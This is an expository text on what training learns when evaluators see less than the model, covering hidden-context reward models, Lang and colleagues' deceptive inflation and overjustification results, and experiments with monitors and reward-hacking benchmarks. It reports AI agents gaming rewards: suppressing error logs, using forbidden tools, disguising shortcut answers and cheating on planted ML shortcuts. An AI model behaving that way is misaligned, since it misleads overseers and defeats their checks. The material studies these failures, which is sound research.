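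If the hidden fact stays the same for a while, a learner may be able to infer it from its consequences. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study when a learner that remembers its past actions and observations in a task can eventually act as well as an expert who knew the fact from the start.

The simplest example has five levers, one of which is correct throughout the task. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. After each pull, the learner sees a plus or a minus indicating whether that lever is correct, but this signal is sometimes wrong. A learner that pulls each lever often enough can work out which one is correct, unless the signal is wrong exactly half the time.

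A learner that copies recorded demonstrations can still go badly wrong. In the recordings, the previous pull is strong evidence of which lever is correct, because the expert made it. In a new task, the learner picks its first lever at random, and that choice becomes part of the history. If the learner interprets this history as it would a recording, it treats its own guess as if the expert had made it.

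Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the four wrong ones 2.5% of the time, and the signal is wrong 30% of the time. The learner pulls lever 1 at random and sees a minus. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that lever 1 is correct by 0.9/0.025 = 36, while the minus multiplies them by only 0.3/0.7. The probability that lever 1 is correct rises from 20% to 79%, although the only real evidence was against it. If the learner treats the pull as its own, it updates only on the minus, and the probability falls to about 10%.

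The first learner will probably pull lever 1 again and become still more confident. Swamy and colleagues call this latching, and cite reports of self-driving systems that repeat their last steering or braking action. If the signal were wrong only 1% of the time, the minus would outweigh the evidence the learner took from its own pull, and it would try another lever. In their simulations, small changes in the reliability of the signal or the expert could therefore determine whether the learner succeeded. A less reliable expert helped the learner that misread its own history, because that learner then treated each pull as weaker evidence. In the settings where it failed, it was still stuck on its first lever after 2,000 pulls and was right in about one task in five. The learner that interpreted its history correctly matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information. Both learners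 computed their beliefs by formula, so the simulations show the effect of the reasoning error but not how often trained networks make it.

An engineer can train a network to draw the right conclusions from its history by letting it act during training. In a method called DAgger, the network acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation the network reached, and engineers add these answers to the training data. The data then contains the network's early guesses alongside expert corrections that don't depend on them. The network therefore learns to infer the hidden fact from the observations that followed its past actions rather than from the actions themselves.

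Swamy and colleagues prove guarantees under two conditions. The first is identifiability: a long enough history supports nearly the same judgements about actions as knowing the hidden fact would. The second is recoverability: the expert could recover from any single mistake while losing at most H in total reward. Let ε be the imitation error that remains after a long time, measured in the situations the learner reaches. In the long run, the learner then earns on average at most εH less per step than the expert. If ε is zero, the learner eventually earns as much per step as the expert.

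For copying recorded data, their bound adds up the errors from every step. This sum can grow without limit even if the errors shrink towards zero. In their example, a learner walking along a cliff falls at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The chance of a fall shrinks with every step, but the chance of still being on the path after 99 steps is only 1%. The example shows how an early error can ruin every later step, but it doesn't show an advantage for DAgger, because the learner can't recover from a fall.

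They also trained networks to control two simulated animals that had to run at a target speed. For HalfCheetah, the expert saw the target, but the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. A learner that copied 25 recorded runs earned less reward when it also saw the last five steps of history. DAgger had no such sharp decline, and after enough time it predicted the expert's actions better with history than without. The other animal, Ant, gave a similar result when the target stayed hidden for the first 200 steps.

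For HalfCheetah, DAgger also received expert answers on 180 further runs, so some of its advantage over copying may come from more data. More data can't explain why history made the copying learner worse, since it had the same 25 runs with and without history. But each method was trained only four times, so small differences mean little.

These guarantees concern average reward over unlimited time, so a finite delay doesn't affect them. In the 1D corridor, DAgger would still teach the learner to go left or right with equal probability until an end came into view. The learner would eventually find the goal, and the wasted steps wouldn't change its long-run average. In the dark lava grid, a learner may never get the observations that would identify the path, because the expert never recommends the switch and stepping into lava ends the task. A learner can get a fact from its history only if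 it has done something that reveals the fact. Imitation doesn't teach it to do this, and methods such as Bayesian exploration are meant to add it.

### Raters whose circumstances the model cannot see

Ratings can also reflect facts that the model doesn't receive. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for any information that affects people's ratings but is missing from the input of the reward model trained on them, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. In the paper's example, a company trains an assistant to advise high-school students on college applications. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The reward model's input includes the answers but not the incomes, so the assistant learns to leave the grants out.

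The raters here know what they want, but combining their comparisons into one score per answer causes a problem. (Raters who lack facts cause a different one.) Suppose a large group of raters compares three answers in pairs, and 60% of them rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, while 40% rank them B, C, A. Each cell of the table gives the share of raters who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

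| | over A | over B | over C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Ranking answers by such sums is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model ranks answers in the same order when trained on unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often. B therefore gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B.

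The reason lies in the logistic curve that links scores to choices. At the scores that minimise the loss, raising or lowering any one answer's score slightly makes no difference. For answer a this requires

Σ σ(r_a − r_c) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over the other answers c, and p(a, c) is the share of raters who prefer a to c. The right-hand side is the answer's sum in the table. The left-hand side is what the model predicts for that sum, and it rises with the answer's score. An answer that wins more comparisons in total must therefore have a higher score.

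In the example, the fitted scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. Engineers who have many ratings of the same pairs can look for such mismatches. If a mismatch persists with enough data, no single set of scores on this curve fits the votes, and hidden context is a likely reason.

The order of A and B also depends on C. If nobody had compared anything with C, A would win with 60% of the votes. A would also win if all of A's supporters falsely ranked C above B, because the sums would become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have a reason to misreport their preferences in this way.

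Whether B is the wrong winner depends on how strongly people prefer one answer to another, which comparisons don't measure. If the majority values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 1 and 0.5, then B is worth 0.94 on average and A is worth 0.6. But if the majority's values are 1, 0.1 and 0 and the minority's are 0.8, 1 and 0.9, A is worth 0.92 and B is worth 0.46. Both sets of values produce the same comparisons, so no algorithm that uses only comparisons can rank the answers by average value in both cases, however many raters there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

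They also show that the reward model does rank answers by their average value if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution to the value of every answer. This restrictive condition may roughly hold for careless raters, but it doesn't hold when one group of people cares strongly about one kind of answer, as with the Pell Grants.

The form of the feedback thus affects what kind of error a missing fact causes. If raters honestly rated the value of each answer on a common numerical scale, a model trained with squared loss would learn the average value, just as the dosing model learned 3 mg. The hidden context would then cause missing-information error but no target error. Comparisons don't record how much each rater cares, so with them the same hidden context can also cause target error. But it is hard to put raters' numbers on a common scale,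 which is one reason to use comparisons.

### Learning a spread instead of a single score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model give each answer a range of possible values, a method they call distributional preference learning. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. It predicts that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

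Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Another version divides the scale into evenly spaced values and gives each a probability. The spread is meant to represent disagreement that would remain even with unlimited data, and not doubt due to a small sample.

This model can fit the votes on A, B and C almost exactly. It might give A a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 20, and give B and C means of 0 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. It would then predict that 60% of raters prefer A to B, 62% prefer A to C, and nearly everyone prefers B to C. A's large standard deviation shows that raters disagree about it. An engineer who ranks answers by their mean will choose A, while one who wants to avoid bad outcomes will choose B. Choosing between them still requires a judgement about whose preferences should count, but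 the model makes that judgement visible.

To measure how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, the paper adapts the explained-variance figure from regression:

r² = Var[μ] / (Var[μ] + E[s²]).

The numerator is the variance of the mean scores across answers, and E[s²] is the average variance within answers. If these are 4 and 1, r² is 0.8, and by the model's estimate, 20% of the variation comes from features it doesn't receive.

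Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. In half the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. A reward model trained on all the comparisons doesn't receive the instruction that each rater followed. In the mean-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. In the other version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively.

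Both versions of r² correctly indicate that combining the data hides something important. But their values differ widely on the same data, so a single value is not very informative, and comparing values between datasets is safer. A low r² also doesn't identify the missing feature. Careless rating can lower r² just as conflicting instructions can, but giving the model the instruction would remove only the conflict.

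The researchers then tested whether this hidden context makes models easier to misuse. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, often by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. For a set of such prompts, the researchers paired a safe response with a harmful one and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each model's scores matched raters' judgments about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. The cautious rule in the table scores each response at the 1st percentile of the model's predicted distribution of scores for that response.

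| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious rule | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced values, cautious rule | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

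Learning a spread didn't help by itself. When responses were ranked by their mean scores, both new models ranked the harmful response higher more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from the cautious rule, which penalises responses that one group of raters would like and the other would reject. In the better version, it cut the standard model's failure rate from 25.1% to 13.4% but lowered agreement on helpfulness by two percentage points.

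The experiment tested only reward models. Training an assistant against one of them pushes it toward high-scoring responses, which might include harmful ones to which the reward model wrongly gives a narrow spread. The researchers also knew which instruction each rater had followed, so they could have trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combined the scores. The distributional method is more useful when nobody recorded how the raters differed, for example because they interpreted the same instructions differently.

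## Predicting what training rewards when the evaluator sees less than the model

A bridge inspector who can judge a bridge only by its visible condition can still give scores that are right on average. A model that learns to predict those scores wastes the sensor data it receives, but its predictions aren't too high on average. If the model does the maintenance, however, it can improve what the inspector sees at the expense of what she doesn't.

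### Choosing between bridges and changing them

In the earlier example, a bridge's safety is A + B + C, where A is its visible condition, B is a strain log from the deck and C is the state of an internal joint. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Suppose a city has two such bridges and will open one to lorries. The inspector gives each bridge a score equal to A, and the city opens the bridge with the higher score, or tosses a coin if they tie.

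At least one of the two bridges looks good three times in four, so the score of the opened bridge averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. Its true safety also averages 0.5, because B and C average zero however good the bridge looks. If the inspector also saw the strain log, the opened bridge's safety would average 0.75, and if she saw all three facts, about 0.94. The missing facts therefore make the opened bridge less safe on average, but they don't make its score too high on average.

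This holds for any score if options with a given score are worth that score on average, the options are drawn independently from the population where that average holds, and the choice depends only on the scores.

A noisy measurement breaks the first condition. If a load test is right on average for each bridge but has random errors, the best result out of many is partly luck, and the chosen bridge will tend to be weaker than measured. Repeating the tests reduces this problem, but it doesn't help when the population of options changes, which happens as soon as someone prepares the options with the score in mind.

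Now suppose a model runs the maintenance and its reward is the inspector's score. The model receives A and B and can do one of two jobs on each bridge. Painting sets A to +1, but the heavy equipment damages the deck and sets B to −1. A hidden repair sets B to +1 and leaves A to chance. Neither job affects the joint.

Painted bridges score 1 but are worth 0 on average, because the good paint and the damaged deck cancel out. Repaired bridges score 0 on average but are worth 1. Training on the scores therefore produces a model that paints bridges instead of repairing them, even though it receives the strain log and could predict the damage. Making the model more capable would not fix this, because it would only find the better-scoring job more reliably.

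An audit of the existing bridges might not have given any warning. Suppose the deck is good on 99% of untouched bridges. An inspector who knows this scores each bridge A + 0.98, and her mean squared error from not seeing the strain log is only 0.04. Painted bridges now score 1.98 and are still worth 0, while repaired ones score 0.98 on average and are worth 1. How much an unseen fact matters depends on how much it varies in the data when a model only predicts, but on how much the model can change it when the model acts.

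### What the evaluator's beliefs reward

Lang and colleagues work out what RLHF rewards in such cases. An assistant's behaviour produces a sequence of states s. Each state earns a reward, and the return G(s) is the sum of these rewards, with later ones possibly discounted. The evaluator sees only a sequence of observations o, from which she forms a belief about s.

Her beliefs fill a table with one row for each possible o and one column for each possible s. The entry b(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after seeing o, so each row adds up to 1. This table is the belief matrix, written **B** in bold to distinguish it from the strain log. Multiplying it by the list of returns gives the value that each view appears to have:

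(**B**G)(o) = Σ b(s | o) G(s), summed over all s.

When she compares two views, she prefers o to o′ with probability σ(β[(**B**G)(o) − (**B**G)(o′)]). This is the logistic curve used earlier, with β measuring how consistently she picks the view that seems better to her. If each course of events always produces the same observations O(s), a standard reward model learns the observed return

G_obs(s) = (**B**G)(O(s)),

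up to a constant. Two courses of events that look alike get the same observed return, however different their true returns. For the bridges, G_obs is simply A. The average of G_obs under a policy π is J_obs(π), the quantity that RLHF maximises, and the average of G is the true value J(π).

The evaluator can be wrong in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define two errors:

- overestimation error, E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s));
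- underestimation error, E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

The table gives the averages for the maintenance model's options, with the decks of untouched bridges again equally likely to be good or bad.

| Policy | Score, J_obs | True value, J | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bridge alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Paint | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden repair | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

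Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher score and a higher average overestimation. It shows overjustification if it has a lower true value and a lower average underestimation. Painting shows both when compared with the hidden repair. Neither definition refers to intentions, so a policy can show deceptive inflation without any plan to deceive.

Overjustification can be harmful even though it makes the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on the details of past work. The supervisor learns more about that work, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

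### Why one of the two must occur

Their main theorem assumes that the policy can depend on the full state and that each state always produces the same observation. It also assumes that the evaluator chooses as described and that training on unlimited comparisons finds a policy with the highest possible J_obs. Suppose this policy, π, isn't truly optimal, and an optimal policy, π\*, has a lower J_obs. Then, compared with π\*, π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

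The proof is short. For any course of events, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over what a policy does gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π),

where the bars stand for averages. Compared with π\*, the policy π has a higher score and a lower true value, so

[J_obs(π) − J_obs(π\*)] + [J(π\*) − J(π)] > 0.

Replacing each J_obs − J with the difference between the two errors turns this into

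[Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁺(π\*)] + [Ē⁻(π\*) − Ē⁻(π)] > 0.

At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, the evaluator overestimates π more than π\*, which is deceptive inflation because π also scores higher. If the second is positive, she underestimates π less than π\*, which is overjustification because π is also worth less. For painting and repair, both brackets equal 1.

The result also covers direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The result doesn't cover assistants that report on their own work, since the observations in the theorem depend only on the state of the world. An assistant that can also write a false report has more ways to make its score differ from the value of its work.

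The converse of the theorem does not hold, so measuring how much the evaluator overestimates policies is not a reliable way to find bad ones. Suppose actions a and b look the same to her, and so do c and d. Their true values are 10 for a, −30 for b, 5 for c and 3 for d. If she thinks the two actions in each pair are equally likely, a and b both appear to be worth −10, while c and d appear to be worth 4. If d also occasionally turns into b, training settles on c. The evaluator underestimates c, yet a is worth twice as much. Lang and colleagues use a case of this form, and others in which the optimal action looks better than it is.

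They also show that luck can produce the same effects. In one example, an episode starts at random in a good or bad state, and the evaluator can't see which. Depending on the rewards, training favours either a policy that conceals a bad start or one that gives up value to reveal a good start.

### How much value training can lose

The theorem doesn't say how large the loss is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate it as a bound. Write Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) for the evaluator's average error about a policy. Since the trained policy scores at least as high as π\*,

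J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ Δ(π) − Δ(π\*).

A worse policy can score highest only if the evaluator's error favours it by at least as much as it loses in true value. Painting loses 1, but the inspector's error favours it by 2. If the evaluator's average error never exceeds e in either direction, training can lose at most 2e in true value. But the error has to stay within e for every policy that training might produce, and most of those policies don't exist when engineers collect the labels.

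In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) analyse an AI whose reward leaves out attributes that matter to people. Lang and colleagues point out that a reward can leave out such attributes when it is based on beliefs formed from limited information.

Optimizing a reward that omits some attributes can raise the true value at first and then lower it. Suppose a crew divides ten days between a bridge's surface and its internal joint. If it spends a days on the surface and c on the joint, the bridge is worth √a + √c, but the crew's reward is only √a. The crew starts with two days on the surface and eight on the joint, which makes the bridge worth 4.24. As it moves time to the surface, the value rises to 4.47 at five days each, then falls to 3.16 when the joint gets no time. The reward rises throughout, so someone who checked the true value early on would have found it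 rising too. If the value were log a + log c instead, it would fall without limit as the joint's time approached zero.

The decline occurs only if work on the surface and the joint draws on the same days and extra surface work keeps raising the reward. If the reward stopped rising after four days of surface work, the crew would have no reason to take the other six from the joint. Changing the rules can also prevent or stop the decline. If the crew may not cut the joint's eight days, any extra days it gets can only raise the value. If the owner occasionally inspects the joint and counts it in the reward once the crew neglects it, the decline stops at the next inspection.

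### Suspicion, trust and the software log

How the evaluator interprets missing evidence can determine which behaviour training rewards. In Lang and colleagues' first example, an assistant installs one software package and may then try to install a second. The user sees only the log, which always shows successful installations and shows failures unless the assistant suppresses the error messages.

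With the values used in the experiments, stopping after the first package is worth 1, installing both is worth 11, a visible failure is worth −4 and a concealed failure is worth −5. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the user can't tell whether the assistant stopped or concealed a failure. Let h be the probability she gives to a concealed failure. The silent log then appears to be worth

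h × (−5) + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − 6h.

Concealing a failure looks better than showing it if 1 − 6h is above −4, which means h is below 5/6. Training therefore favours openness only if the user is more than 83% sure that silence means failure. If she dislikes concealment more, so that a concealed failure is worth −4 − r, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), which falls to one half when r is 5.

Suppose the second installation works half the time and h is 50%. Installing openly is worth 3.5 and appears to be. Installing with errors suppressed is an example of deceptive inflation. It is worth 3 but appears to be worth 4.5, so RLHF selects it.

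A more suspicious user can also make the outcome worse. If the second installation works only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the first package, which is worth 1. But a user who is 90% sure that silence means failure values the resulting log at −4.4. RLHF then selects an open attempt at the second installation, which is worth −2.5. This is overjustification, because the assistant gives up 3.5 units of value to avoid looking as if it had concealed a failure.

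RLHF does not select stopping here, however suspicious the evaluator is. If the installation fails, an assistant that tried it and suppressed errors leaves the same silent log as one that stopped. If the installation succeeds, the evaluator sees the success, so trying looks better overall than stopping.

In the second example, a normal installation logs only errors, so success is silent. The assistant can also produce a long success report that the user would rather not read. Stopping after the first package is worth 1, quiet success 6, success with the long report 5, and failure 0. The installation works half the time, so installing quietly is worth 3 on average and installing with the long report is worth 2.5. The quiet installation is therefore the best choice.

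Let t be the probability the user assigns to quiet success when the log shows nothing. Stopping then appears to be worth 1 + 5t, which is more than 2.5 if t is above 0.3. A user with t above 0.3 therefore trains an assistant that stops and gets credit for work it didn't do, while a user with a lower t trains one that writes long reports. Neither user gets the quiet installation, because it sometimes leaves a visible failure and otherwise looks exactly like stopping.

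Lang and colleagues tested these thresholds by training reward models on a simulated user's choices and computing the best policy for each learned reward. In the first example, behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted. In the second, the theory's predictions held in all but four settings, where the assistant wrote long reports although the theory predicted that it would stop.

### Would a better evaluator help?

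Lang and colleagues give a case in which the problem isn't that the evaluator reasons badly about silence, because no answers she could give would make training favour the best action. Suppose action a leads to a visible outcome worth 0, while b and c lead to outcomes worth 1 and 10 that look the same to her. One time in ten, c leads to a's outcome instead, so c is worth 9 on average and is the best choice. If she prefers what b and c usually show her, training selects b, because b shows it every time. If she prefers a's outcome, training selects a.

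If the evaluator knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly about the environment, J_obs equals J, because her best guesses average out to the truth, like the class averages in the earlier example. If an inspector knows that the model always paints, she knows that the deck is damaged and gives painted bridges 0. If she knows that it always makes hidden repairs, she gives each bridge A + 1, which averages 1. She doesn't need to see the strain log or the bridge.

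Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. It also requires the inspector to know about each policy she judges, not only the one in use. Suppose she learns that the current model paints. She now gives good-looking bridges 0 and bad-looking ones −1, because she assumes that nobody has touched the bad-looking ones. If engineers freeze these scores and train again, painting scores 0 and hidden repair scores −0.5 on average, so training still rewards painting more than repair even though the inspector is right about the current policy.

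Engineers could instead correct the algorithm. Standard RLHF misspecifies how the evaluator chooses by treating her choices as if she had seen everything. Given her belief matrix, an algorithm could search for rewards that explain her choices based on what she did see.

Even then, her choices might not reveal what she wants. Suppose an open bridge is either sound, worth 5, or cracked, worth −15. The two look the same to the inspector, who thinks that 80% of such bridges are sound, so she values an open bridge at 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 1. She can also compare it with a closed bridge, which is worth 0.

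Her choices would be identical if sound and cracked bridges were both worth 1, or if sound bridges were worth −3 and cracked ones 17, since 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 17 is also 1. A model trained on the last pair of values would crack bridges if it could. More comparisons won't rule out that pair, because all three pairs predict the same answers to every question she could answer.

The general result has two parts. The kernel of **B**, written ker **B**, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever she observes. Adding −4 to the value of a sound bridge and 16 to that of a cracked one is such a change. The image of Γ, written im Γ, contains every set of returns that can come from adding up rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues prove that her choices determine the true returns up to a constant and any change that belongs to both, that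 is, to

ker **B** ∩ im Γ.

They call this set the ambiguity. The second part matters because it can remove doubts that the first leaves. Suppose some comparisons involve a bridge that later carries a heavy convoy. Only a sound bridge can do that, so the inspector then knows that the bridge was sound. If other comparisons reveal the value of the convoy itself, her choices determine the value of the sound state, and the average of 1 then determines the value of the cracked state.

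In the second software example, the ambiguity disappears in a similar way. A silent log means that the assistant either stopped or succeeded quietly. We can work out the value of stopping from the user's choices about logs she can interpret with certainty, and then work out the value of quiet success from the average value of the silent log. The ambiguity remains in the first example because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the user's choices determine only a weighted average of the two values. A reward function that greatly favours success with errors suppressed therefore fits her choices as well as the true one.

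Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that uses the simulated user's true belief matrix. In the table, suspicion is h and trust is t, as defined above.

| Setting | Standard RLHF selects | RLHF with the user's beliefs selects | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, 50% success, 50% suspicion | Install, suppress errors | Install, suppress errors | Install openly |
| First example, 10% success, 90% suspicion | Install openly | Stop | Stop |
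| Second example, 50% success, 90% trust | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| Second example, 50% success, 10% trust | Install with a long report | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Using the right beliefs gave the best policy in three of the four settings. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these results, in the setting with 10% success and 90% suspicion, to luck, because the ambiguity was still there. The theory explains the other two, both in the example without ambiguity. They ran each experiment ten times and always got the same policy, so randomness between runs doesn't explain the pattern. But the experiments used tiny environments and a simulated user whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly.

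Small mistakes about the belief matrix cause only small errors in the inferred returns if there is no ambiguity. If there is, some reward functions that fit the choices perfectly can lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does. Nobody has a real user's belief matrix. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, and suggest modelling people's expectations about the features that matter to them.

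These examples bear on whether missing information is a separate problem from misspecification. The loss in the second example came from a wrong model of the user, and correcting that model removed the loss without showing her anything new. The ambiguity in the first example remains even with a correct model of the user and unlimited data. Engineers could call the resulting reward a wrong target, but they couldn't learn the right one from the user's choices.

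### Missing facts and limited skill in language models

An evaluator can have all the facts and still fail to distinguish two behaviours. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score from a flawed evaluator. They use "reward hacking" for behaviour that raises the measured reward but fails at the intended task. In their account, an evaluator compresses many features of a behaviour into one score, and training then pushes the model towards behaviour for which the score is wrong.

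The fabricated argument may be fully visible, in which case a better mathematician could reject it, but even a highly skilled evaluator couldn't detect a damaged deck from a photograph of fresh paint. Training rewards the bad behaviour in both cases, so engineers can't tell from the trained model's behaviour which problem they have. They can find out by giving the same material to evaluators with more time or expertise. If the labels improve, the first evaluators lacked time or skill. If the labels improve only after evaluators see further records, the original material was missing facts they needed.

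Early evidence mixed the two problems. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied raters with limited time.

Li and colleagues' experiments come closer to separating them. They trained three small language models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, on tasks that offered a forbidden shortcut. In SearchQA, an agent answers questions by searching, but it can also use a tool that gives the correct answers. When engineers reward only task success, the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent used that tool.

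Their proposed method adds a second language model, the monitor, which reads the full record of the agent's actions and writes a critique. A third model, the verifier, checks whether the record supports the critique. If so, the monitor gains reward and the agent loses some. The monitor gains nothing for correctly reporting that it found no deception, and it loses reward for a false accusation or missed deception. The researchers update the monitor faster than the agent so it can keep up with changes in the agent's behaviour.

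They compared this method with five others: rewarding task success alone, adding general safety training, penalising the agent with a fixed monitor that gives only a verdict, training the agent to monitor itself, and using their own critique-writing monitor without training it. The table shows how often agents used the forbidden tool in SearchQA.

| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
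| None on this task | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Reward for task success only | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Full-record monitor, not trained | 48.0% | 97.3% | 24.8% |
| Full-record monitor, trained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The painted bridge example predicts the jump from under 1% to almost 100%, because the reward leaves out a fact that the agent can change, and training leads the agent to change it. The two monitors receive the same record and differ only in training, so the gap between them is due to skill, and a full view was not enough on its own. But the necessary skill doesn't seem to require a large model, because a trained monitor with 3 billion parameters also reduced the 8-billion-parameter agent's forbidden tool use to zero.

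After training on task success alone, the agents disguised answers from the forbidden tool as ordinary search results in only 5% to 15% of cases. A careful reader of the full output might have noticed the tool use in many of the other cases.

The trained monitor also made the agents more successful at the real task. With it, they answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the forbidden tool, compared with 16% to 33% before any training on the task. In WebShop, a simulated shopping task with two restricted tools, 67% to 86% of attempts succeeded without those tools. Li and colleagues report an average lead of 39.8 percentage points over the strongest alternative on that task, but the lead was 64 points for Qwen3 4B, 50 for Gemma 3 4B and only 5 for Qwen3 8B.

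The other tasks are weaker evidence that the evaluator's partial view caused the deception. In WebShop, the untrained models used the restricted tools more than once per attempt, and after training on task success they averaged about one use. In a role-playing task, the agent has a bad motive or has made a mistake, and a user asks about it. Li and colleagues write that training on success drove deception to nearly 100% in all tasks, but their figures for this task don't support that. Deception rose from 88% to 93% for Gemma 3 4B, fell from 81% to 77% for Qwen3 4B and fell from 69% to 31% for Qwen3 8B. All three models earned more reward after this training, including the two that became less deceptive.

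With the trained monitor, the deception rate in the role-playing task was 6% to 9%. Another language model classified which replies were deceptive, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 93% of 480 samples.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested larger models and examined where the evidence of cheating appears. They gave seven AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three machine-learning tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raises an agent's score on a public test but not on a hidden one. In one task, the agent can copy answers from near-duplicates in the training data. In another, the labels are set by coin flips, so the honest result is about 50% accuracy and any substantial gain on the public test is spurious.

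Two language models judged each run from its full record, which included the agent's actions, its final code and its score on the hidden test. On average, they classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rates were 82.5% and 72.5% in the two tasks with leaked answers, and 16.3% in the coin-flip task. Telling agents not to rely on such shortcuts reduced the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

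Both judges found reward hacking in 681 runs. In 409 of these, or 60%, at least one judge considered the shortcut directly visible in the submitted code. An evaluator who saw only the public score would have missed these shortcuts, but could have found them by reading the code, given enough time and skill.

Prasad and colleagues don't say how many of the other 272 cases were visible only in the full record. Some might also have shown up as a poor score on the hidden test. The clearest cases are the 41 coin-flip runs in which both judges found reward hacking based on the agent's actions, not directly on its code. In these runs, the steps the judges cited covered a median of 52% of the interaction, compared with 31% across all reward-hacking runs. Someone who received only the final code would have lacked much of this evidence.

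These shares describe where the judges found evidence, not how often a human reviewer would have caught the shortcut. The judges were also less reliable on hard cases. Each matched the human label on 19 of 25 runs that the researchers had selected mostly for difficulty. Prasad and colleagues tested finished models without training them further, so their results don't show that partial views during training caused the behaviour.

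In 404 of the 681 runs (59%), the agent itself identified the specific shortcut in writing or questioned whether the method was valid.

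## Asking a model about facts the evaluator cannot check

The bridge inspector can't see a damaged deck, but the maintenance model receives the strain log, so she could ask it whether the deck is sound. An honest answer would give her the information she lacks. But training also shapes how a model answers questions, and she can grade only the answers she can check.

### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set this problem in an imaginary building built to protect a diamond. A model called the predictor receives the view from a camera and a plan for operating the building's locks and machinery, and predicts what the camera will show if the plan is carried out. People judge the predicted videos, and a search program looks for plans whose videos they will like.

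Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would still look fine. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense contain information about the swap, because it couldn't otherwise predict what the camera will show. More cameras would help, but a capable enough search might find a plan that makes every video look fine.

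They would rather add a second part to the network, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers would train it on simple plans, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly about complicated plans.

Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it in human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in the room, the translator checks the points on the pedestal. The human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would conclude.

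| Plan | What happens | What the video shows | Translator: still there? | Simulator: still there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, used in training | The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Simple, used in training | A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| Complicated, not used in training | A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters fit every label that people get right. The loss depends only on the answers and the labels, so it is the same for both, and more correct labels would not distinguish them. A wrong label would favour the simulator, which reproduces the mistake.

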